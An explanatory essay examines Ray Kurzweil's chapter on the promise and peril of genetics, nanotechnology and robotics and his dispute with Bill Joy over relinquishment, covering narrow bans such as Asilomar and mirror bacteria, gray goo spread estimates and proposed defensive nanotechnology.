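# Kurzweil's "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR" and his reply to Bill Joy

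## Bill Joy's warning and what Kurzweil accepted

"The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR" is the eighth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and technology forecaster. GNR stands for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil wrote the chapter as a reply to "Why the future doesn't need us", an article in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* in which the computer scientist Bill Joy called for limits on research in all three fields. Conference organisers liked to pair the two men as optimist and pessimist, but they agreed on more than this pairing suggests.

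Joy came from within the industry he criticised. As a graduate student he wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and in 1982 he helped found the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He became its chief scientist in 1998 and, according to a profile by Manifest Technology, co-chaired the committee that advised the US president on information technology. Markoff (2000) reported the essay as a break with the industry's usual self-congratulation. Joy took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously partly because Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind.

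### The meeting at Lake Tahoe

Kurzweil and Joy met in September 1998 at Telecosm, a technology conference that the writer George Gilder held at Lake Tahoe. Kurzweil had just debated the philosopher John Searle on whether a machine could be conscious, and the two continued the debate in the hotel bar, where Joy was sitting. Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The debate's moderator recalls in Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021) that Kurzweil forecast in the book that people would upload themselves into computers within thirty years.

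The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Readers don't learn that he wrote it until they turn the page. Kaczynski argues that if machines come to do everything better than people, either people will let the machines make the decisions and become so dependent on them that switching them off would be suicide, or a small elite will keep control and have no further use for everyone else. Joy called the crimes murderous but "saw some merit in the reasoning".

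In the mid-1980s, while working on an earlier book, Kurzweil worried that genetic engineers could make new diseases, but he kept quiet so as not to give anyone ideas. After critics complained that the book described only benefits, he set out to cover both benefits and dangers in the next one.

Joy spent the following year showing the Kaczynski passage to friends. One of them, the computer designer Danny Hillis, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected progress in chips to stall around 2010. He now thought it could continue for another thirty years, which by 2030 would give machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. He judged that this was enough for the intelligent robots he had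 always considered science fiction. Kurzweil recalls in *The 21st Century* that some nanotechnologists later chided him for having started Joy on this course.

### Joy's argument

In this debate, genetics means reading and rewriting the DNA of living things. It could cure most diseases, but it could also be used to engineer a plague. Nanotechnology means building things molecule by molecule. Its advocates hope to build nanobots, robots the size of molecules or cells, but nanobots that copy themselves might consume the Earth's living matter, a scenario known as gray goo. Kurzweil uses "robotics" to mean strong AI, his term for artificial intelligence at or above the human level. The danger is a machine that outthinks people and does not care about them. Joy uses the word more literally and pictures a robot species that makes improved copies of itself.

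Joy connects the three fields through self-replication, in which a thing makes a working copy of itself and the copy can do the same. "A bomb is blown up only once," he writes, "but one bot can become many". Forty rounds of doubling turn one object into about a trillion.

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a large one.
2. Making them takes knowledge. It does not take rare materials or large facilities.
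3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction on a scale that once took a state.
4. Neither leaving the Earth nor building shields will save humanity from this.
5. Humanity must therefore give up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy calls the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and contrasts it with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Governments developed most of those weapons, largely in military laboratories. A nuclear bomb needed materials that hardly anyone could get and designs that states kept secret, and biological and chemical programmes tended to need large plants. But companies are developing GNR for sale, and the knowledge spreads freely.

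At the opening of his chapter, Kurzweil tells the story of Nate Ciccolo, a fifteen-year-old who built a papier-mâché model of an atomic bomb for a school project in 2000, after finding 563 web pages on bomb design. The model was disturbingly accurate but harmless, because Ciccolo had no plutonium. Joy fears a technology that, unlike an atomic bomb, doesn't depend on a material that can be withheld.

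The two categories overlap, since smallpox copied itself long before anyone could edit a gene. Biological weapons therefore already had the property that Joy finds most alarming. He argues that more people will soon be able to make such weapons, and that some of them will want to. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he remarks. He also thinks a laboratory accident could release gray goo.

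Joy argues more briefly against the alternatives. He says that colonising space would abandon most people, and that the colonists might take the same troubles with them. He thinks shields would come too late and be as dangerous as what they guard against. The only realistic alternative he can see is relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a technology or a line of research. His argument by elimination succeeds only if relinquishment is workable, and for that he relies on the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

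### Where Kurzweil took Joy's side

Kurzweil accepts nearly all of Joy's argument up to the proposed remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), his first full answer to Joy, he says he often ends up defending Joy's position on feasibility against commentators he finds shortsighted. In the 2005 chapter, he adds that this defense often takes up most of his time in his debates with Joy.

Kurzweil accepts self-replication because he thinks nanotechnology requires it, since nanobots are useful only by the trillion and the practical way to make that many is to let them multiply. He also accepts that small groups could do enormous harm, citing two examples from biology. The estimate in "Dark Winter", a war game at Johns Hopkins University, was that releasing ordinary smallpox in three American cities would kill a million people. In 2001, Australian researchers who had altered the mousepox virus found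 they had accidentally made a strain that, by his account, the mousepox vaccine could not stop.

He also adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" for a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity, and existential risks are extreme in both. Kurzweil applies the term strictly, excluding a terrorist's nuclear bomb, which would be a profound but local disaster, and including an all-out war with the American and Russian missile arsenals, which would threaten everyone. He says an engineered virus that spreads easily, stays hidden for a long time and then kills would "debatably" qualify too. Natural viruses seldom combine these traits, and people living today descend from those who resisted the common ones, but an engineer could design a virus to overcome that inherited resistance. Kurzweil then lists self-replicating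 nanobots and hostile strong AI.

Joy quotes Kurzweil as believing that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through", with the caveat that people have always accused him of optimism. Taken literally, this allows for a risk of just under one half. Joy also cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent, and gives no calculation for either figure. In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil gives no odds but says he expects constructive uses to dominate. He recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 percent. If Kennedy was right, humanity has already survived one risk of that size, but this offers little reassurance to anyone who expects several more.

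Kurzweil defended Joy most sharply against Michael Dertouzos, who headed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, like Kurzweil, rejected relinquishment. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), Dertouzos rejected it because he doubted the forecasts. He argued that faster chips are not smarter, let alone able to reproduce. He also argued that people cannot foresee what a technology will lead to, and gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, whose builders wanted to save money on computers. He would wait until something more than imagination supported the dangers.

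In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters printed in the magazine, Kurzweil replied that self-replication does not need intelligence, since software viruses copy themselves without it. He expected engineered biological viruses to follow shortly, and self-replicating nanotechnology to arrive in the 2020s, if not sooner. He also argued that, even without foreseeing every use of biotechnology, people can see the danger of every college laboratory being able to make a new pathogen.

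These dates rest on what Kurzweil calls the historical exponential view. He holds that the pace of change doubles about every ten years, whereas most people assume it will stay the same. If each decade is counted at the pace reached by its end, the twenty-first century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or roughly 20,000, years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, which is the figure Kurzweil gives. Counting each decade at its opening pace halves the total. The arithmetic is correct, but the doubling is less certain because, unlike transistors, the "paradigm shifts" he says are doubling have no agreed unit.

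Dertouzos replied that exponential change does not extend to the people who use the machines, whose needs and passions have hardly changed in thousands of years. He argued that the ratio of good to evil uses stays about constant because the ratio of good to evil people does. This misses Joy's point, and I think the mistake is fatal to the argument if the premise about access holds, because a constant share of malicious people does far more damage once each of them can start an epidemic. Events have also supported Kurzweil on machine intelligence, but his date for nanotechnology looks much worse.

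George Gilder, at whose conference the affair began, and Richard Vigilante also doubted that the dangers were feasible, and Kurzweil again sided with Joy. Brown and Duguid (2001) made a different complaint in *Don't Count Society Out*. They took self-replication seriously but thought that technological prophets have tunnel vision, predicting where technology will go while leaving out the society around it, which makes threats look larger and remedies smaller. The complaint applies to Kurzweil as much as to Joy because, as Kurzweil remarks in *The Human Machine Merger*, the two men share a vision of what is coming.

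### Why the good and the bad come together

Dertouzos could reject relinquishment by doubting the danger. Kurzweil had accepted the danger, so he needed another argument, which the words "deeply intertwined" in his title sum up. He argued that the skills used to cure people can also be used to kill them, so no one can abolish the dangerous skills and keep the useful ones. In gene therapy, for instance, researchers replace a virus's genes with a healthy human one, which the virus then carries into the patient's cells. Someone with the same skills could put the gene for a toxin into a flu virus.

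Under the heading "Broad Relinquishment", Kurzweil supports this by again quoting Kaczynski, whom he at first calls only an "observer". Kaczynski argues that modern technology is a single system, so nobody can discard the bad parts and keep the good. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil agrees that the parts are entangled but disagrees about the balance of benefit and harm. Kaczynski concludes that people should renounce all modern technology, while Kurzweil concludes that they should keep it and manage the risks.

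Kaczynski's passage shows that fields of technology depend on one another, but Kurzweil also needs to show that each useful technique doubles as a weapon, which the gene therapy example does. Entanglement alone favours neither man, because the question is still whether technology as a whole is worth having. Kurzweil points to the past to argue that it is. Two centuries ago, women in Sweden, which then had the longest life expectancy on record, could expect to live about thirty-five years, compared with almost eighty-five for Japanese women in 2005. He asks who would want to go back, and few would. But humanity survived the dangers that came with these gains, so the record is weak evidence about dangers it might not survive.

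Joy would not have disputed that the promise and peril of GNR are intertwined. He writes that small advances, each sensible on its own, add up to great danger, and that GNR does not divide neatly into commercial and military uses. He and Kurzweil disagree about how finely the dangerous parts of GNR can be separated from the rest.

### From the essay to the chapter

Much of the 2005 chapter had already appeared in *Promise and Peril*, published in *Interactive Week* on 23 October 2000. The article includes the Kaczynski passage, the warning that giving up technology would be "economic suicide", the claim that bans on whole fields would drive research underground, and the suggestion that Joy and Kurzweil differ only on the "granularity" of relinquishment.

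In 2000 Kurzweil wrote that a routine laboratory would "soon" have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb; in 2005 he wrote that such means had existed since the 1980s. In the meantime, he had come to see defence as urgent. In a 2003 article, excerpted in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he calls defence a race and argues that future dangers look worse than they are when people imagine them striking today's unprepared world. In the 2000 essay, he said little about robots beyond asking who could be sure that they would stay friendly to "mere humans". He repeats the question in the 2005 chapter, changing the phrase to "mere biological humans", and this time tries to answer it.

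By 2005, Kurzweil had three answers to Joy. He proposed banning particular dangerous designs but not whole fields, building defensive technologies faster than attackers build weapons, and, for strong AI, fostering good values in the society that creates it.

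## Relinquishment: whole fields or particular designs

Under the heading "The Idea of Relinquishment", Kurzweil considers three answers to the question of how much technology people should give up. Kaczynski would give up all modern technology. Others would give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil rejects both of these forms of broad relinquishment. He supports the third answer, fine-grained relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs, experiments or publications while the field goes on.

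Kurzweil treats the environmentalist Bill McKibben as a milder Kaczynski. McKibben argues in *Enough* (2003) that people already have sufficient technology, and he compares technology to beer, of which one is good, two may be better, and eight are a mistake. Kurzweil answers that the comparison leaves out everyone who is still sick or poor, for whom progress means a cure. He also overstates the breadth of McKibben's position. In *Enough*, McKibben mainly opposes the genetic engineering of future children, and he accepts gene therapy for people who are already ill.

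### The case against giving up whole fields

Kurzweil spreads his case over several passages of the chapter. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. GNR will come out of hundreds of small steps in many separate projects, each harmless in itself and most of them useful.
2. Nobody can therefore stop GNR without stopping technical progress in general, and only a worldwide totalitarian state could do that.
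3. Even then the work would continue underground, in the hands of the least responsible people, while the researchers who build defences would lose their tools.
4. Meanwhile, people would die for lack of the benefits.

Joy agrees that the technology advances in small steps, but it doesn't follow that the end product is unstoppable. Kurzweil calls nanotechnology the inevitable result of miniaturisation, with key features shrinking by a factor of about four per dimension every decade. Chipmakers have kept shrinking transistors since 2005, but nobody has built a self-replicating nanobot. Building one would take separate research, which governments could decline to fund without affecting the chip industry. Joy feared that the last step to self-replication might be small and sudden, in which case a ban would have to start much earlier and cover useful research. How broad a ban must be therefore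 depends on how much research separates the dangerous product from useful work, which varies between technologies.

Joy had a counterexample to the claim that relinquishment requires a totalitarian state. In 1969 the United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons, reasoning that they are hard to develop but easy to copy, so its own programme would end up arming its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries. But these governments gave up a kind of weapon and kept microbiology, so the example shows that free countries can agree on a narrow ban, but not that they could give up a whole field.

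The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created some. Joy had expected verification to be hard. He wrote that policing GNR would take a system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering company laboratories and computer networks. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it. This would be intrusive, though well short of totalitarian. Kurzweil also wants computer-assisted surveillance, to catch people who abuse the technologies he would leave legal.

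The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Kurzweil's claim that banned work continues in secret. It gives less support to his claim that a ban disarms the defenders, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows research for protective purposes and other countries went on making vaccines. In 2000 Kurzweil warned that terrorists would end up with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". This assumes that they could keep up without an open field in which to train scientists and buy equipment. The Soviet Union did so with the resources of a state. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make a working biological weapon in the early 1990s.

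Specialists now worry that much narrower bans could also hamper defenders. In July 2026 the US government announced an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. Infectious disease experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that this could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy still allows researchers to develop vaccines and treatments, so the dispute is about which risky experiments that work requires.

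Kurzweil's main example of the harm done by delay is Golden Rice, a strain engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. He reports that lack of the vitamin blinds half a million children a year, and he blames Greenpeace and other opponents for at least five years' delay. Even Joy thought the rice "probably a good thing". But part of the delay was technical, since the first version contained too little beta-carotene and scientists did not publish a much richer one until 2005. The Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024.

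Kurzweil also says that a million Americans die for each year that treatments for heart disease are delayed. Heart disease killed about 650,000 Americans in 2005, so even a perfect cure could not have saved that many. He is right that delay causes deaths, but counting lives can also favour a ban. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2005, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have saved 65 million lives in expectation, more than died of all causes that year. The deaths caused by delay therefore tell us little about whether a ban is justified until we know whether it would lower or raise the risk of extinction, which depends on the claims about secret work and defenders.

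The philosopher Max More attacked Joy more harshly in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that a partial ban would be worse than none because only responsible people would comply. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because believers give up little and might gain everything. More thought Joy's bet looked equally good only if relinquishment meant giving up little and was likely to work.

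Unlike Kurzweil, More argues that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he values knowledge and progress above "mere survival". This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks progress requires survival. But More also leaves room for voluntary limits on inherently dangerous methods where safer ones exist, which is close to Kurzweil's position.

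Kurzweil's argument leaves out the possibility of changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in a 2002 article on existential risks and called it differential technological development. He agreed that a ban on a lucrative technology would probably fail, but funders and governments can still slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors come before engineered plagues. A lead of a few years might be enough, and gaining it would not require global control. It is hard to tell in advance which work is protective, because the skills used for gene therapy can also be used to weaponize a virus. Kurzweil wants far more money for defence, but apart from the occasional moratorium he says little about slowing any technology.

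### Giving up particular designs

Kurzweil's best precedent for a narrow ban is the moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s. Early in that decade, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a common microbe carrying the gene for a poison might escape. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and they ruled out a few experiments. Kurzweil says the moratorium lasted ten months, but July to February is seven. According to ORF Middle East, the conference shaped the US rules on gene splicing and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

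Kurzweil writes that biologists have followed the Asilomar guidelines strictly, with no reported accidents in thirty years. This seems to conflict with the mousepox accident he describes in the same chapter, although that virus never escaped. Asilomar also had unusual advantages, since the field was small, many of the researchers knew one another, and the government that paid for much of the work could enforce the rules. The organisers were trying to prevent accidents and kept biological warfare off the agenda, whereas Joy feared deliberate harm at least as much as accidents.

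The Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler founded with Christine Peterson, drew up similar guidelines for nanotechnology decades before anyone could need them. The main guideline is that nobody should build a replicator that can copy itself in the natural environment. Designers should also make replicators traceable, avoid letting them evolve, and share the means of making them only with people who accept the guidelines. The institute also suggests making replicators depend on some material not found in nature.

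Kurzweil endorses the main guideline with two exceptions: defensive nanobots that would protect the environment from hostile ones, and probes sent to explore other planetary systems. The probes would replicate far from Earth, but the defensive nanobots are a large exception because they would operate all over Earth, in the environment the guideline is meant to keep free of replicators.

He also favours banning replicators that carry their own copying instructions. A bacterium has such instructions in its DNA and passes them to its offspring, so nobody can switch it off from a distance. Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture takes the instructions away:

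1. Engineers give the replicator the machinery to assemble parts, but no instructions for copying itself.
2. A secure central server sends it the instructions, which engineers can encrypt and set to expire.
3. The replicator follows them and builds a copy, but does not hand them on.
4. The copy has to get its own instructions from the server. If the operators stop sending, the copying stops.

Nanotechnology has one safety advantage over biotechnology, because self-replicating machines can be designed to depend on instructions sent from outside, while living cells carry their own. Kurzweil hopes to extend this advantage to the body eventually by replacing the nucleus of each cell with a tiny computer that receives its genetic code wirelessly. Doctors could then stop a cancer by shutting off its cells' ability to copy themselves.

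Kurzweil admits that a determined adversary could alter the design so that each machine keeps the instructions and passes them on. Engineers could make the memory too small to hold the full set, but the adversary could enlarge it. He thinks encryption would help only for a time, judging by how easily people broke the copy protection on music. He concludes that the guidelines will probably prevent accidents, but that each layer of protection stops only attackers below a certain level of skill. More adds that reckless developers won't adopt the safeguards at all. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore works best on people who already mean well, and Kurzweil has to rely on defensive technology to stop everyone else.

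### How far Kurzweil and Joy still differed

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil describes Joy's remedy as halting progress in "broad fields such as nanotechnology". In the 2005 chapter, he reports that Joy calls this a misreading. Joy had told him by email that the emphasis belonged on the words "technologies that are too dangerous", and had suggested banning self-replicating nanotechnology and keeping the gene sequences of pathogens off the internet. By then Joy was a venture capitalist who invested in nanotechnology for energy. Kurzweil agrees with both suggestions, with two exceptions, and directs his attack on broad relinquishment at McKibben instead.

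The wording of the *Wired* essay favours Joy, who wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge" and "certain GNR technologies" and never called for an end to a whole field. But he didn't say which technologies he meant, and he thought the uses of GNR were harder to separate than those of nuclear technology, so it was fair for readers to conclude that he wanted a broad ban.

The two men soon agreed completely on one case. In October 2005, a few weeks after Kurzweil's book came out, scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed some 50 million people in 1918, and the US government put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) condemned the decision to publish the genome. They argued that it was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because making the virus takes no rare material and the virus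 could kill tens of millions of people, while a bomb in a city might kill one million. They said scientists could have published particular findings, such as a mutation that helps to explain the virus's virulence, and shared the full genome only with colleagues who gave security assurances. The Foresight Institute remarked at the time that the same reasoning would one day apply to artificial molecular machines.

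In the chapter, Kurzweil compares removing information from the internet to sweeping back the ocean with a broom. He and Joy conceded the same difficulty in the article, comparing their request to getting horses back into a barn. The two positions are compatible because keeping a genome off the internet is much easier than removing it later.

The article is harder to reconcile with his claim that open knowledge helps defenders. His evidence is that programmers could fight computer viruses because they were free to study them. But a programmer can send out a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes at least months, which gives anyone who misuses a published genome a long head start. Kurzweil's principle seems to hold where defenders can act quickly. For pathogens, he falls back on sharing with trusted people, which requires someone to decide whom to trust.

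Kurzweil and Joy devoted only two sentences to the case for publishing the genome, on the insights that might help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. There were other reasons to publish. A federal biosecurity board had reviewed the research and supported publication, and scientists had already published five of the virus's eight gene segments. A bird flu was killing people in Asia, and virologists wanted to know how an earlier bird flu had adapted to humans. Giving only approved scientists access to the genome might have shut out laboratories in the countries most at risk. Nobody is known to have used the sequence in an attack in the twenty-one years since, but that is only weak evidence that nobody will.

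US policy has since moved closer to Kurzweil and Joy's position, and in one respect it goes further. They objected to publishing the genome but not to rebuilding the virus. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) counts bringing back an extinct pathogen as dangerous gain-of-function research if the consequences for society could be serious, and forbids federal funding for it.

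### Mirror-image bacteria

The clearest current test of fine-grained relinquishment is the mirror bacterium, a hypothetical organism. Many of the molecules of life could take either of two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria evolved to recognise the usual forms and might fail to stop it. Most antibiotics would fail too. The bacterium could then spread through people, crops and wild animals.

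In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The scientists did not accept built-in safeguards as a solution, so their position is stricter than the Foresight guidelines. One of the 38, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell.

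Mirror bacteria are unusually well suited to a narrow ban. They cannot evolve from existing life, so someone would have to build them on purpose and at great expense. They would also be very dangerous and offer little that chemists can't get in other ways. Individual mirror molecules are promising as drugs because they last longer in the body, and chemists can make them without a living cell. "Mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous," the biologist Sebastian Oehm says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. A brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which the United Nations University presents on its website, also distinguishes mirror molecules from mirror bacteria in this way.

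By late 2026 the ban was still mostly voluntary. No group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), written for RAND, estimates that the ability to make one is perhaps ten to thirty years away. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 conference on the legacy of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium immediately. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary pledges from scientists and funders.

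The United States has gone furthest. A footnote to its July 2026 policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the experiments the government will not fund. The policy does not apply to companies that spend their own money, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such work in the country would require a new law. Researchers may still design organisms on a computer unless they work with countries or institutions on a list of security concerns. No treaty mentions mirror life, though some experts want to bring it under the Biological Weapons Convention.

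Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects drug-resistant natural germs to be the greater threat. Even if he is right, banning mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, because they have so few uses.

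The harder dispute is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in a cell that build proteins. A mirror version could make large amounts of useful molecules, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Some scientists want to forbid making one. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Oehm wants the limit on research set well short of a mirror bacterium, so that someone who crosses it slightly does not put the world at risk, but doesn't say exactly where. A stricter limit would rule out more useful research, and Kurzweil's objections to broad bans would apply to it more strongly. Biologists have not yet agreed on where to set the limit.

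## Defensive technologies and the race against attackers

Kurzweil wants society to give its highest priority to defensive technologies, so that defenses against determined attackers stay ahead of the weapons, or at worst "a quick step behind". He expects this to work if governments pay for defensive research and regulators let researchers move fast, because defensive knowledge grows along with the dangers.

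In the longer run, Kurzweil relies on each new technology to defend against the dangers of the one before it. He says engineered viruses are the main threat until the 2020s, when nanobots in the bloodstream will be able to destroy any virus. But he considers self-replicating nanobots a greater threat than viruses, because they can be stronger, faster and more intelligent than anything biological. He says strong AI will keep the defences ahead of these nanobots, but he names no later technology to defend against strong AI itself. Kurzweil (2006) later explained the principle behind this sequence: a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it meets.

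Joy doubted that defensive shields could be ready in time or safe, and he drew on the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defences might let through only a few per cent of missiles but that a national shield was nonsense. Letting through a few per cent would be worse with replicators, because a single survivor could start multiplying again. Clarke also expected the technology for a total defence to produce weapons far more terrible than missiles. Kurzweil's own sequence partly supports this, because the nanobots that end the danger from viruses then become a danger themselves.

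### How fast gray goo could spread

Kurzweil estimates how quickly the gray goo scenario could unfold to show why defences must be in place beforehand. Living matter suits hostile nanobots because it supplies both carbon and energy. He assumes 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms in the Earth's living matter and 10⁶ in each nanobot, so a single nanobot would have to multiply to about 10³⁹ to consume it all. That would take 130 doublings, or about 3.6 hours at 100 seconds each.

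Kurzweil's figure for carbon is far too high. He started from an estimate of all the organic carbon on Earth, most of which lies in rock, and counted it as living matter. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) puts the carbon in living things at about 550 billion tonnes, give or take a factor of 1.7. That is 2.8 × 10⁴⁰ atoms, about 36,000 times fewer than Kurzweil assumed. The time hardly changes, however, because that difference is only about fifteen doublings.

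| Case | Growth needed | Doublings | Time at 100 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nanobot, Kurzweil's biomass | 10³⁹ | 130 | 3.6 hours |
| One nanobot, modern biomass | 2.8 × 10³⁴ | 115 | 3.2 hours |
| Nanobots already seeded everywhere | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 83 minutes |

Kurzweil adds that goo released at one site could not work this fast, because nanobots travel slowly and would need weeks to circle the globe. He is more afraid of an attack in two phases. In the first, the nanobots spread everywhere but take only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. By the modern estimate of biomass, together they would then contain about 550 grams of carbon, scattered over the whole planet. In the second phase, they multiply in place and finish in 83 minutes. Seventeen minutes before the end, they would have consumed only a thousandth of living matter.

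Kurzweil took the figure of 100 seconds from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who had calculated it as a minimum. But Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, also worked out physical limits that Kurzweil leaves out of his calculation. Travel time is the easiest of these limits to overcome. Nanobots carried by the wind would take about a month to cover the Earth from one site, but six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

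Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas estimates that making a kilogram of nanobots would release about 100 megajoules. To warm the Earth by no more than about 4°C, which he thought climate monitors would notice at once, the goo would need about twenty months to consume everything. Faster goo would heat the Earth more, and above the boiling point of water the nanobots would start to ruin their own raw material. To keep the Earth's surface below that temperature, the last doubling alone would have to take about twelve days. A design a thousand times more efficient could complete that doubling in about 1,000 seconds, but nobody knows how to build one. On Freitas's main estimate, then, the 83-minute attack would take at least several weeks.

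Heat would give little warning in the early stages, since half a kilogram of nanobots has no noticeable warming effect. In one of Freitas's cases, heat begins to slow the nanobots' replication only when they weigh 50 million tonnes in total. The remaining seventeen doublings take seven months, which gives defenders time to act if they have the means.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, objected that the goo could kill living things by cutting them into small pieces and convert the remains into more nanobots later. Freitas's heat limit restricts how fast that conversion can happen, but killing might take much less energy. McCluskey's objection seems right, though the nanobots would still have to multiply enough to reach everything they cut up.

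Freitas is more reassuring about accidents. The designs he examined need far more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. He thinks a nanobot able to eat every kind of organism could come only from long and deliberate effort. Kurzweil (2006) agrees that accidents are not the main danger, and compares making such a nanobot by mistake to accidentally assembling an atomic bomb. This is a good answer to Joy's fear of a laboratory accident, but it doesn't address the danger that someone will build one on purpose.

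### The nanotechnology immune system

Kurzweil proposes a nanotechnology immune system to defend against an attacker. Nanobot sentinels spread through the environment would watch for foreign replicators, even very sparse ones. When the sentinels found any, the system would quickly produce defensive nanobots to destroy them, much as the body multiplies immune cells during an infection.

Kurzweil and Freitas disagree about whether the defenders must be able to copy themselves. Freitas would station small factories around the world in advance that could make defenders in large numbers but could not copy themselves. Kurzweil thinks this would work for a while. Once strong AI is designing the attackers, he expects them to become too varied and sophisticated for any fixed system, so the defenders would have to multiply on the spot.

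Even a defence that doubles as fast as the attackers will remain heavily outnumbered if it starts that way, because the ratio between them stays the same. Both designs depend on finding the attackers while there are still few of them, which in the two-phase attack means finding half a kilogram of carbon in the whole living world. Freitas's design has the advantage of being harder to turn into gray goo, whether by a fault or by a hacker.

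Joy objected that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking the living world it was meant to protect. Kurzweil replies that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body too, as in autoimmune disease, and nobody would choose to live without one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because engineers would have only one biosphere on which to test their shield. Evolution developed the human immune system by trial and error over a vast number of animals, and a failure kills only one of them.

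In Kurzweil's imaginary dialogue at the end of the chapter, Charles Darwin makes the best version of the objection. He says that defensive nanobots spread thinly through all living matter look just like the first phase of the stealth attack, and that a hacker could supply the second phase by altering their software. Kurzweil's character replies, "We'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" and then admits that whether the defences can be trusted will depend on software security.

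The immune system also weakens Kurzweil's case that free-living replicators are coming anyway. Several nanotechnologists, including Freitas, had pointed out that factories can make nanobots without releasing anything able to reproduce. Kurzweil answered that people would want replicators for other reasons, including the immune system. If factories could supply the immune system, one of the main reasons for building replicators would disappear.

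### Computer viruses as a precedent

Kurzweil's evidence that defenders can keep up comes from computer viruses. People feared that the first viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but programmers responded to each new one and kept the damage to a small fraction of what computers are worth. Kurzweil gives much of the credit to an almost unregulated industry. Some object that computer viruses seldom kill anyone. He replies that this strengthens his argument, because more people are willing to release a virus that is unlikely to kill, and fewer people bother to fight it.

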